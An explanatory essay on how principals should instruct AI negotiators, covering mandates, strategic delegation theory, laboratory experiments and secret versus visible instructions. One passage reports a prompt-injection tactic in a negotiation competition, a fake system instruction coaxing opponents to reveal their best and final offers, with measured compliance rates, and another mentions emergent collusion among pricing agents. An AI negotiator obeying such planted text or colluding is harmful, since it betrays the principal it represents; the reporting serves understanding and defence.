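# What instructions humans should give AI negotiators acting on their behalf

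## What does a principal decide when it sends a delegate to bargain?

An AI negotiator is an AI system, usually a language model working from written instructions, that bargains on behalf of someone else. It might bargain over a second-hand bicycle or a freight contract, with a person or another AI system. People sent others to bargain for them long before AI existed, and the terms for this arrangement come from law and economics. The principal is the person, firm or government with a stake in the outcome. The delegate is the human or machine that negotiates for the principal. The delegate's mandate is all the instructions and powers the principal has given it.

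### A used car

Suppose a car owner has a standing offer of 17,000 dollars from a dealer. A private buyer is also interested, and could get an equally good car elsewhere for 20,000. If their talks fail, the owner will sell to the dealer and the buyer will get the other car. These are their best alternatives to a deal. A party's best alternative determines its reservation value, the worst terms it would truly accept rather than have no deal, which is 17,000 for the seller and 20,000 for the buyer. Both prefer any price in between to walking away, so the bargaining zone is 3,000 dollars wide.

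At a price p, the seller gains p − 17,000 and the buyer gains 20,000 − p. These gains total 3,000 at any price, so the price only determines how the two sides split the value the deal creates. At 18,500, each side gets 1,500. At 19,600, the seller gets 2,600 and the buyer gets 400. If the buyer had found an equally good car for 16,500, no price would suit both sides. The right outcome would then be no deal, which a delegate told only to "get a sale" would miss.

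Two more numbers matter in practice. The target is the result a party works towards, say 19,500 for an ambitious seller. The opening offer is the first figure a party proposes, say 21,000, and it can lie outside the bargaining zone because nobody expects to settle there. Normally neither side knows the other's reservation value, and much of bargaining is guessing it.

### The parts of a mandate

Suppose the owner goes away for a month and leaves the sale to a delegate. A single number will not be enough for long, because the buyer will eventually ask for something it does not cover. A full mandate has nine parts.

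| Part | What the principal settles | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What counts as a good result | The highest price, or a quick sale at a decent one |
| Stated limit | The worst terms the delegate may accept | Nothing under 17,000, or under some higher figure |
| Trade-offs between issues | How much of one thing makes up for another | Winter tyres may go in for at least 200 dollars extra |
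| Commitments | Positions that are costly or impossible to abandon later | A published fixed price |
| Disclosure | Which facts the delegate may reveal | The service record, but not the dealer's offer |
| Power to conclude | Which deals bind without further approval | Any cash offer of 18,500 or more |
| Duty to refer back | Which proposals must go to the principal first | Anything from 17,000 to 18,500, or any payment by instalments |
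| Power to reopen | Whether the delegate may renegotiate after agreement | Up to 300 dollars off if an inspection finds a fault |
| Rules of conduct | What the delegate may not do even where it would pay | No invented rival bidders |

The limit a principal gives its delegate can differ from its reservation value. An owner who would accept 17,000 may tell the delegate to refuse anything under 18,000.

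Principals can easily leave trade-offs out of their instructions, which costs them money. If the car's owner could sell the tyres elsewhere for 200 dollars and the buyer would pay 600 for a set, including them in the sale widens the bargaining zone from 3,000 to 3,400 dollars. A delegate that knows only the lowest price for the car has no way to find the extra 400.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) puts mandates of roughly this kind into the prompts of AI negotiators in 1,764 test scenarios, ranging from refunds and hospital bills to private sales. Each prompt sets two thresholds. The delegate may accept anything better than the first without asking, must never accept anything worse than the second, and must ask the principal about anything in between. In 28 percent of the scenarios, the delegate needs the principal's consent before sharing some documents. In 47 percent, the mandate forbids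 mentioning one sensitive fact that would be tempting to use. In 30 percent, the principal tightens the limit on the third turn, and the delegate fails the test if it keeps bargaining to the old one.

### The other side reacts

A person who asks an AI system to translate a letter does best to describe the result they want as exactly as possible, since the instruction doesn't change the letter itself.

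A car buyer, on the other hand, adjusts to what they believe the delegate is allowed to do. A buyer who believes that the delegate may go down to 17,000 dollars would sensibly offer that, or slightly more, and wait. If the buyer believes that the delegate cannot sell below 19,000, paying 19,000 beats paying 20,000 for the other car. The owner's wishes are identical in both cases, but the price differs by about 2,000 dollars. So an instruction influences the other side as well as the delegate when the other side knows or guesses it. The instruction that best describes the principal's wishes may therefore not be the one that serves them best. The economist Thomas Schelling starts from this point when he argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede.

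A delegate that reveals its principal's limit can lose everything it would have gained beyond that limit. Liu measured an extreme case, using a simple rule-following program as the delegate. On a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful delegate could reach, the program averaged 0.70. Liu then added one sentence to its messages that revealed the limit, without changing its strategy, and the score fell to 0.00. Liu had scripted the opponent to offer exactly the limit once it learned it, so the result largely follows from the setup and is little evidence of how opponents behave. Liu points out that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, but a principal would be unwise to rely on that.

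A principal can misstate more than its limits to its own delegate. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. In most of them, delay made a deal worth less, and the prompts told both sides how much less for each. These patience settings accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A firm need not write its true patience into the prompt, and Liang and Xu treat the stated patience as a free choice, with the best setting depending on the model and on whether it buys or sells. However, both models took the announced figures as given, whereas a real supplier would have good reason to doubt them.

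A principal can gain by misdescribing its wishes to its delegate, even when the opponent never sees the instructions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), users describe their payoffs to learning algorithms, which then play a game against each other repeatedly. A user can gain by giving its own algorithm false payoffs, because the opposing algorithm adapts to the resulting play. But the other user can do the same. In one class of games the paper analyses, when both users misreport as well as they can, each ends up as well off as if both had been honest.

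Haggling over a price leaves less room for error. If the owner forbids any sale under 19,000 and the buyer forbids any purchase over 18,000, the car goes to the dealer and nobody gets the 3,000.

### How an AI negotiator receives its mandate

The simplest way to instruct an AI delegate is with a written prompt, which the model reads before the first message arrives. Liang and Xu explicitly describe the prompt as the agent's mandate. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran an international competition in which entrants wrote and refined prompts, and the resulting agents bargained with one another more than 180,000 times.

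Writing down what one wants is harder than it sounds. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues separate two failures. The principal may be unable to state its preferences fully or consistently, and the agent may misread what the principal did state. They expect more trouble where the principal cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while someone buying one also cares about things like the commute, schools, layout and neighbours. An interview can draw out wishes that people would leave out if they wrote their instructions unprompted. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial marketplace among the company's employees, an AI model interviewed each participant for under ten minutes, and the answers shaped the prompt for that person's agent.

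A principal can also set limits in code, because a language model usually follows its prompt but sometimes does not. A coded limit is an ordinary program between the model and the other side, which can block any offer to sell below 17,000 whatever the model has written. Pactum, which sells negotiation software to large buyers, has its clients fix rules and thresholds before launch and sends anything outside them to the client's staff, according to its *Capture savings*. Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, an account by an entrant in the competition, advises letting the language model handle the wording and conventional algorithms handle the sums and constraints. This is a vendor's advice, but the reasoning is sound for any limit that can be stated as a number. It applies less well to secrets, because a program that checks prices will pass a polite message explaining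 that the owner already has an offer of 17,000 from a dealer.

### What changes when the delegate is a machine

Principals set much of a human delegate's mandate through pay. A seller who wants an agent to hold out for more can offer a steeper commission, and one who wants a quick sale can pay a flat fee on closing. AI agents, as Shahidi and colleagues observe, get no utility from money, so principals have to set these priorities in the instructions instead.

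Choosing the model is, in effect, part of writing the mandate, because the model can affect how the gains are split. Liang and Xu gave models from three companies the same style of prompt and had each model bargain against a copy of itself. The buyer's average share of the gains was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen, although none of the principals had asked for a generous seller or buyer.

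An AI negotiator can be copied at almost no cost. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to start negotiating earlier, keep going longer and run many negotiations at once, because they are limited by computing power rather than human time. The car owner could assign a separate copy to each interested buyer. The copies would then have to share news, since a firm offer of 18,200 from one buyer raises the owner's reservation value to 18,200 in all the other conversations. A mandate can therefore be out of date within a day. Copying also multiplies mistakes. If a firm sets a bad limit for a thousand copies, they can make a thousand poor deals before anyone checks, whereas a human salesman would make them one at a time.

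An AI negotiator can reach its principal at any moment, whereas an ambassador before the telegraph might have waited weeks for an answer. In Liu's test, asking the principal a question only uses up one of ten turns. In practice, it also takes up the principal's attention, which people often delegate to save. Shahidi and colleagues therefore count knowing when to act and when to defer among the central problems in designing such agents. Easy contact is also a strategic disadvantage, because a delegate that can get an answer in seconds cannot plausibly claim that it has no way to ask its principal for a better offer.

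A human delegate would not mistake a customer's letter for instructions from head office, but an AI delegate can make this kind of mistake because it receives both its mandate and the opponent's messages as text and does not always keep them apart. In prompt injection, another party exploits this weakness by planting text that the AI system treats as an instruction. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful entrant in the competition that sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Liu tried planted instructions on 17 openly downloadable models and found that they complied in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes, depending on the model. Liu ran the models with extended reasoning switched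 off or set low, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Where firms use AI negotiators in 2026

The established use of AI negotiators is buying from suppliers. Walmart has more than 100,000 of them. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, it turned to software because about a fifth had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, and hiring enough human buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in. By June 2026, Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone were using AI agents for supplier deals on a large scale, according to MIT Sloan.

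Companies differ in the powers they delegate to AI negotiators. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), which draws on more than six years of research with large companies, reports that Walmart let its system settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At Maersk, the system bargained and a human expert approved the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used systems like Maersk's for maintenance and operations contracts.

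Haggling for private individuals is newer. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. In July 2025, CarEdge launched an AI negotiator for car buyers that contacts dealers from its own email address and phone number. Its chief executive said it had more than 2,000 paying customers within weeks, according to Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). That count and the savings he advertises are the company's own figures.

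Most of the consumer agents that arrived in the autumn of 2026 buy without haggling, so their mandates cover little more than when they may complete a purchase and when they must check with the principal. In October Walmart announced that customers could let an outside AI agent shop through their accounts, according to the Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent buy freely up to a limit such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars. Amazon blocks such agents from its shop. But in November its business-software store, AWS Marketplace, began letting companies give agents a budget and rules for which purchases need a person's approval, as Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company working with AWS on the scheme, told Shao that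 he expects agents to make more of the small, frequent purchases alone, while humans stay involved in deals of seven figures or more.

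## Can it pay to give the delegate aims that differ from one's own?

Principals usually want a delegate who shares their aims. An owner who pays a salesman commission, for example, wants him to care about the price as much as the owner does. In bargaining, though, a principal can sometimes do better with a delegate who cares about something else or has no power to concede. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for giving a delegate aims or limits unlike one's own in order to change how the other side behaves.

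### Schelling's argument

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer. The buyer says he won't pay more than 16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay 17,000 than lose the house. Now suppose the buyer is a company that sends an agent. Its board has authorised the agent to pay at most 16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this and prefers 16,000 to no sale, the seller's best choice is to accept 16,000. The agent gets a better price than the board could have got in person because the agent has less freedom to raise the offer.

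Schelling also describes a delegate who could concede but has reasons of its own not to. A driver who threatens to sue over a minor crash may well be bluffing, since the lawsuit could cost more than it wins. An insurance company's threat is more believable because it has many later accidents to settle and so has a reputation to protect. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes extortionists who use thugs or sadists to collect. A victim might doubt that the boss would bother to hurt someone who can't pay, but would not doubt that a sadist would.

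Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of a famous game theory book he hadn't read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

The economist John Vickers applied the idea to firms in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985), showing that a firm that pursues maximum profit does not always earn it. In his simplest example, firm B has a market to itself and firm A is deciding whether to enter. Suppose B earns 10 million dollars alone, 4 million if it shares the market peacefully and 1 million if it starts a price war. A would earn 3 million in a shared market and lose 2 million in a war. Once A has entered, a profit-seeking B will share, because it earns more that way than by fighting. A can work this out, so it enters. But if B's owners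 have appointed a manager who cares about market share above everything and would fight, A stays out, and B earns 10 million without a price war.

### Two firms that choose how much to produce

In these examples, only one side gives its delegate aims that differ from its own. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) examine what happens when rival owners can all do this.

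Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 dollars a unit, and the market price is 100 dollars minus the total number of units they produce. Each owner wants profit but can pay its manager for a mix of profit and revenue, with a weight w on profit and 1 − w on revenue. The owners set and reveal these pay schemes, and then the managers simultaneously choose how much to produce.

Profit is revenue minus cost, so the manager's mix comes to

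w × (revenue − cost) + (1 − w) × revenue = revenue − w × cost.

The manager therefore acts as if each unit cost 40w dollars. This is the perceived cost, k. If w is 1, the manager wants what the owner wants and k is 40. A lower w makes the manager more aggressive.

A manager with perceived cost k₁ who expects the rival to make q₂ units does best by making

q₁ = (100 − k₁ − q₂) / 2.

So for every two extra units the manager expects from the rival, he makes one fewer. When both managers respond to each other in this way, firm 1 produces

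q₁ = (100 − 2k₁ + k₂) / 3,

and firm 2's output follows the same formula with the costs swapped.

If both owners pay for profit alone, the result is the same as if they ran the firms themselves. Each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60 dollars, and each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400 dollars.

If only the first owner uses a mixed pay scheme, k₂ stays at 40. Firm 1 then makes (140 − 2k₁)/3 units, and its true profit per unit is (20 + k₁)/3. Its total profit, the product of the two, is largest when k₁ is 25. At that value, firm 1 makes 30 units, firm 2 makes 15 and the price is 55. The first owner earns 450 and the second 225.

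The first owner gains from overproduction only because the other manager sees the aggressive pay scheme, expects high output from firm 1 and cuts back. If firm 2 had kept making 20 units, firm 1's 30 units would have pushed the price down to 50 and firm 1's profit down to 300.

The second owner can do the same. Each owner does best with a perceived cost of 35 minus a quarter of the other's. When both do this, both perceived costs are 28, which means a weight of 0.7 on profit. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price falls to 52 and each owner earns only 288.

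| Who pays partly for revenue | Perceived costs | Units made | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 40 and 40 | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| The first owner only | 25 and 40 | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both owners | 28 and 28 | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

Neither owner gains by going back to paying for profit alone. Against a rival whose manager acts on a cost of 28, an owner who does so earns 256 instead of 288. Each owner therefore prefers an aggressive manager whatever the other does. As a result, both earn less than if they had both paid for profit alone, and their customers pay 8 dollars less per unit.

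Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' aims less if they are unsure of their costs when setting the managers' pay.

### Two firms that choose their prices

The result reverses when the firms set prices and their products differ. Suppose 40 customers each buy one unit, which still costs the firm 40 dollars. At equal prices each firm gets 20 customers, and each dollar of price difference moves one customer to the cheaper firm. If both managers pursue profit, both charge 60 dollars and each owner earns 400, as before.

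Here an owner gains from a less aggressive manager. Suppose the first owner puts a weight above 1 on profit, which means docking the manager's pay for revenue. The manager then acts as if a unit cost 55 dollars and charges 70. The rival faces less competition and raises its price from 60 to 65. The first firm sells 15 units and makes 30 dollars on each, so its owner earns 450. If the rival had stayed at 60, charging 70 would have earned the owner only 300.

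The rival does even better, making 25 dollars on each of 25 sales, or 625 dollars. When both owners choose the softness that suits them best, both managers act as if the cost were 60 dollars and charge 80, and each owner earns 800. The whole gain comes from customers paying higher prices. Real customers would buy less as prices rose, so the example exaggerates the gain.

Whether a principal gains from a tougher or a softer delegate depends on how the other side responds to toughness. If the other side's best response is to back off, the two sides' choices are strategic substitutes, and a tougher delegate is better. Output decisions usually work this way. If toughness provokes toughness and restraint invites restraint, as is usually the case with prices, the choices are strategic complements, and the principal does better with a softer delegate.

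Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, show both effects with the same set of customers. The firms' owners change their delegates' aims by putting a positive or negative weight on the rival's profit. Delegation raises each owner's predicted earnings from 44.4 to 67.2 when the firms set prices, but lowers them from 73.5 to 67.2 when the same firms choose quantities.

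### A tougher delegate for the car

Haggling over a price is mostly like choosing quantities, because the more one side insists on, the less the other can ask for.

In the used car example, the owner will accept as little as 17,000 dollars and the buyer will pay up to 20,000. If negotiators settle halfway between the worst terms each would accept, the owner and the buyer would agree on 18,500 in person. If the owner instead sends a delegate who earns a tenth of whatever the car brings above 18,000, the delegate has no reason to sell for 17,500, although the owner would. If the buyer knows how the delegate is paid, the halfway point moves to 19,000. After paying the delegate 100 dollars, the owner has 18,900, which is 400 more than from bargaining in person.

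The buyer can respond by appointing a delegate who gains nothing from a purchase above 19,000. The two delegates then settle at 18,500, theّ same price the principals would have reached themselves, but each principal now has a delegate to pay. Owners in the duopoly who both delegate are certain to lose some profit, while principals who both delegate in bargaining risk losing the whole gain from trade, because two delegates who are both too stubborn will not agree.

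Ordinary commission works the other way and makes a delegate too eager to sell. Suppose a delegate who gets 3 percent of the price has an offer of 18,000 and thinks the buyer might go to 19,000. Selling now earns the delegate 540 dollars, and holding out successfully would earn 570, so the delegate should hold out only if about 95 percent sure of success. The owner, who can fall back on the dealer's 17,000, stands to gain 1,000 now or 2,000 later, and would hold out if the chance of success were better than even. So a principal who wants a stubborn human delegate, or just a faithful one, should pay a share of the amount above some threshold instead of a share of the whole price.

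Patience has a similar effect. In the standard model of haggling, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to them. Suppose the seller makes the first offer and both sides lose 10 percent a round. The seller then gets about 53 percent of the 3,000 dollars at stake, or 1,580. The seller's share rises to about 69 percent, or 2,070, with a delegate that acts as if it were losing only 5 percent a round. If the buyer sends an equally patient delegate, the seller's share falls back to about 51 percent.

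In this model both sides know everything and agree at once, so acting patient has no downside. Real negotiators don't know each other's limits and can wait a long time to find out. Every extra day that a patient delegate waits would hurt a seller who needs the money this week. But this seller also has the most to gain from sending a delegate, because a buyer who met the seller in person might notice the hurry.

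Toughness can also backfire before the talks start. Suppose a buyer would have to spend 300 dollars to travel to the car and have it inspected. If the seller's delegate is known for leaving buyers with only 200 dollars of gain, this buyer will stay at home. A seller who depends on strangers making the trip may do better with a delegate known to be reasonable.

### What people do in the laboratory

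Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested almost exactly the quantity duopoly above. They set the price at 60 minus total output and dropped the costs, which leaves profits essentially unchanged.

Their subjects were 72 students in Berlin, half of them owners and half managers. At the start of each of 15 "years", every owner chose one of two contracts. One paid the manager for profit alone. The other, the predicted contract, added a sales bonus that made the manager act as if costs were 12 lower. Everyone in a market saw both owners' choices before each manager picked an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

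Owners mostly refused the bonus. They chose it 17.8 percent of the time when the same two firms met throughout and the managers made four output decisions a year. When each firm faced a new rival every year, they chose it 16.1 percent of the time, and no owner chose it in the last five years. Huck and colleagues had expected the theory to do well with changing rivals, so they tried to give it the best chance of succeeding by adding a version with one output decision a year, but the figure rose only to 26.7 percent.

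The owners were right to refuse, because managers without the bonus didn't back down enough when their rival had it. They should have cut output to 16 units while the manager with the bonus made 28. Instead they made 21 to 23 units on average, and those with the bonus made only 24 to 26. In the markets where the same firms kept meeting, an owner who offered the bonus alone earned 293 points on average. When neither owner offered it, average output implies that each earned roughly 420. Strategic delegation works only if the other side's delegate backs down, and these students preferred to give up some pay rather than let a rival profit from being aggressive. Huck and colleagues think this is because people dislike earning less than their rivals.

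Potters and Yang got a different result with 180 subjects in the Netherlands, where owners could choose from a whole range of incentives for their delegates. In the game that works like quantity competition, the average owner gave its delegate a weight of 1.38 on the owner's own earnings and −0.38 on the rival's, almost exactly the predicted 1.4 and −0.4. As expected, this left owners worse off. They earned 64.5 points on average, compared with the 73.5 predicted without delegation. Some delegates in a weak position punished aggressive rivals here too, but not enough to make aggression clearly unprofitable.

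The theory's prediction that owners would choose cooperative delegates held up less well. In the game that works like price competition, the theory predicted that owners would have their delegates give 40 percent of the weight to the rival's earnings. Instead, owners leaned towards toughness on average and earned 44.6 points, far below the predicted 67.2. The delegates were already cooperating more than the theory predicts, so owners had little reason to make them softer. Together, the two experiments give more support to the trap in which both sides send aggressive delegates than to the case in which both gain by sending soft ones, and even the trap depends on the other side's willingness to yield.

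Neither experiment involved bargaining, but Huck and colleagues cite one by Fershtman and Uri Gneezy that did. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate. One likely reason is that people hesitate to reject an insulting offer when rejecting it also costs the delegate money. An AI delegate has no pay to lose, so a principal probably shouldn't count on this advantage.

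Evidence from real companies fits the theory loosely. Potters and Yang cite Kedia's 2006 finding that executives' pay depends less on profit and more on sales in industries where firms tend to back off from aggressive rivals. But they warn that the influence may run both ways, with pay also shaping how an industry competes.

### Does it work with AI delegates?

A principal who wants a sadist as a human delegate has to find one, but can make an AI negotiator stubborn in seconds by typing "treat any price under 19,000 as a loss". That ease does not make the instruction an effective commitment, because the other side may never see it and the principal can delete it just as quickly.

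The duopoly works as the theory predicts, at least with simple learning algorithms. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* includes a game in which two firms report their costs to their own algorithms, which then choose the output. In the paper's units, each firm earns 1/36 if both are honest. If only one understates its costs, it can earn 1/32, and if both understate them as well as they can, each earns 1/50. These are the same proportions as 400, 450 and 288. The algorithms keep adjusting towards whatever would have paid best against the rival's past play, so they never punish a rival out of resentment as the Berlin students did. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes escape the trap by understating them so far that the rival stops producing. It then earns more than it would have by being honest.

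Language models learned from human writing, so they might behave more like the students. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write strategies for a social dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the others although all do better by cooperating. Models told to be aggressive mostly wrote strategies that did worse than the neutral or cooperative ones. ChatGPT-4o wrote better aggressive strategies than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the prompt used the language of game theory, and asking the models to refine their strategies also made the aggressive ones more effective. These models date from 2024, so current ones may well write better aggressive strategies.

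A delegate's aims can also change by accident. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The experimenters tried two opening statements of the goal, with 21 runs of each, and concluded that seemingly harmless wording can substantially change market outcomes. A firm might therefore send a softer or tougher delegate than it meant to. The experiment doesn't test Schelling's argument directly, though, because no principal chose an aim that the rival could see and respond to.

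A principal can also have a reason to misstate its wishes even when the other side will not react. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, had 25 language models bid for a client in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The one competing bid was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300, whatever the client did. A client who values the item at 200 should then bid 100, for an average gain of 33. But Dube reduced each bid without the model's knowledge, counting only 40 percent of any amount above 40. A bid of 100 became 64, and the average gain fell to 29. The client could recover the loss by claiming to value the item at 380, since the model would then bid 190, which would be reduced to 100.

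Overstating the value helped the principal with every model. When there was no cap, seventeen of the models bid exactly as a perfect bidder would, and for these the best overstatement averaged 76 percent. Dube proves that, with rivals' behaviour fixed, a principal gains by misleading its delegate only when the delegate isn't already making the best available choice. If the model itself takes the cap into account and looks for the best bid the cap allows, the principal no longer has a reason to mislead it. This is a reason for the car's owner to tell the model about any limit that a separate program will impose on its offers.

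## Do instructions have any effect if the other side cannot see them?

Suppose a buyer values the used car at 20,000 dollars and sends a delegate with orders to pay at most 18,000. The seller then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. As with Schelling's house, a seller who can read those orders will ask for 18,000, and the buyer gains 2,000. If the buyer had negotiated in person, the seller could have asked for 19,900, and the buyer would have paid it to gain 100 dollars.

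A seller who cannot see the orders may reason that a sensible buyer would let the delegate pay 19,900 dollars, since a gain of 100 dollars is better than nothing, and ask for that price. If the limit really is 18,000, the delegate refuses and the car goes to the dealer. Compared with a sale at 19,900, the buyer loses 100 dollars and the seller loses 2,900.

A seller who is instead convinced that the limit is 18,000 will ask for 18,000. The buyer then has no reason to raise the limit, because the delegate never hears a higher price. So a secret instruction can work if the seller guesses it, but the seller needs some reason to guess 18,000 rather than 19,900.

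### Games in which secrecy removes the effect

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can commit a delegate. He found that, under certain conditions, secret contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as having no delegates. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. If a game has only one equilibrium outcome, then under those conditions sending a delegate with a secret contract does not change it.

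The two firms that choose how much to produce are in this position. When pay schemes were visible, an owner who was the only one to reward revenue got the rival to cut its output to 15 units, and earned 450 dollars. If the rival cannot see the scheme but expects it to be aggressive and makes 15 units, the owner does better by secretly paying for profit alone. The manager then makes 22.5 units instead of 30, and the owner earns 506 dollars. The rival can work this out, so it doesn't cut back to 15. The only stable result is the ordinary one, in which each firm makes 20 units and earns 400 dollars. Secrecy helps the owners here, because with visible schemes both would send aggressive managers and earn only 288 dollars each.

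Haggling over the car has many Nash equilibria. In one, the seller asks for 18,000 and the buyer would refuse anything higher. If the buyer negotiates in person, the threat to refuse is empty, because the buyer would pay 19,000 if the seller demanded it. A delegate with a firm limit of 18,000 would refuse that demand. Secret delegation adds no new equilibrium here, but it can make the threat credible.

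### The assumptions that let a secret instruction work

Katz's negative result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting enough effort and sharing risk, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that a principal adopts only to manage its agent can also commit the agent towards outsiders. For example, a car buyer doesn't need to see a salesman's contract to guess that the salesman earns commission and wants to close the sale.

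An AI negotiator doesn't need commission to make it work, so its principal mostly can't use this route. Standard rules could still have a similar effect. If a firm sets one discount limit for thousands of small purchases because individual limits aren't worth the trouble, a supplier can guess that the limit is real, since the firm's reason for it has nothing to do with that supplier.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives another reason to believe that a delegate has a tough instruction. In its example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer 5 dollars and the responder 1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder negotiating in person would accept the low offer. But the responder can pay to send a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract rewards the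 delegate for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, and the weak contract rewards it for accepting either. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract.

A low offer earns the proposer 5 dollars from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer earns 1 dollar from either. The proposer should therefore make the high offer only if at least 80 percent sure that the delegate is tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the mere presence of a delegate gives the proposer good reason to be this sure, because there is little point in hiring a weak one. A weak delegate who accepts the low offer leaves the responder with the same dollar they could have had in person, minus the delegate's fee.

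The argument holds only under these assumptions:

- The other side can see whether it faces the principal or a delegate.
- The principal could have bargained in person, and hiring a delegate costs something, but less than the better offer is worth.
- The principal has no other reason to hire a delegate, such as saving effort or using its expertise.
- Only one side can send a delegate.
- The principal cannot renegotiate the delegate's contract once bargaining has begun.

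AI negotiators break several of these assumptions. They cost very little, and principals often use them just to save time. A supplier contacted by Walmart's negotiating software cannot conclude that the software has tough instructions, because Walmart has so many suppliers that it would use software anyway. The principal can also rewrite the prompt during the talks.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations in which delegation helps even though outsiders cannot see it. How much it helps depends partly on whether the principal tells the delegate what to do or rewards it for results. The principal can use a prompt to give a direct instruction, such as "Never pay more than 18,000", or to offer a bonus for every dollar saved below 18,000 and let the delegate choose its own plan.

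Fershtman and Kalai's other factors are repetition and the chance that the other side learns the instructions. Both probably matter more for AI negotiators than for most human ones. If a firm uses the same prompt in a thousand negotiations, its suppliers can compare how theirs went and eventually work out the firm's limit.

A principal who relies on a secret limit still takes a risk that a visible limit avoids. If the seller guesses the limit slightly wrong and asks for $18,500, the buyer loses a deal worth $1,500. Unless the buyer has reason to expect a correct guess, the buyer does better to let the delegate accept any price the buyer would actually accept.

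### What people assume about a delegate with secret orders

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested this in the ultimatum-game experiment mentioned earlier. Proposers gained from using a delegate whether they had to use one or chose to. But when the responder sent a delegate whose orders the proposer couldn't see, the responder's share fell. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer.

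Koçkesen and Ok's argument predicts the opposite. In their argument, the proposer reasons that nobody would pay for a weak delegate, but the proposers in the experiment seem to have assumed that someone bargaining for another person would rather accept than fight. A car dealer who thinks AI systems are polite and eager to please might assume the same about a buyer's AI negotiator. A buyer who expects a take-it-or-leave-it price could then be worse off with an agent whose instructions are secret than with no agent.

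### Partial visibility

The other side often has some evidence about a delegate's instructions. A seller might hear the buyer's limit from a colleague, or see a document that may be out of date. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the other side observes eliminates the advantage of committing first.

In the example of the two firms, suppose the rival gets a report of the owner's pay scheme that is right 99 times in 100. If the rival is certain that the owner has chosen the aggressive scheme, it will dismiss any contrary report as a mistake and still make 15 units. The owner can then switch to paying for profit alone and earn 506 dollars, just as if the scheme were secret. So the rival can't be certain that the owner has chosen the aggressive scheme.

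*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. If the owner sometimes picks the ordinary scheme at random, the rival has a reason to take the reports seriously. Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with this kind of random choice, and when the noise is small, its outcome is close to the one with perfect visibility. Laboratory results also suggest that imperfect evidence is useful. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

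If the other side must pay a small amount to see a commitment, the commitment can lose its effect, just as it can with noise. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, both sides then get the same payoffs as if the commitment were invisible. A rival that is sure what it will find won't pay to check, and an owner whom nobody checks has no reason to stick to the aggressive scheme. A principal that wants its instructions to influence the other side should therefore make them free to read and easy to check.

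### When each side can read the other's instructions

If both sides' instructions are visible, the principals can use them to cooperate as well as to threaten each other. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that visible contracts can support cooperation even between principals who meet only once. Computer programs make this especially simple, because one program can read another before it acts.

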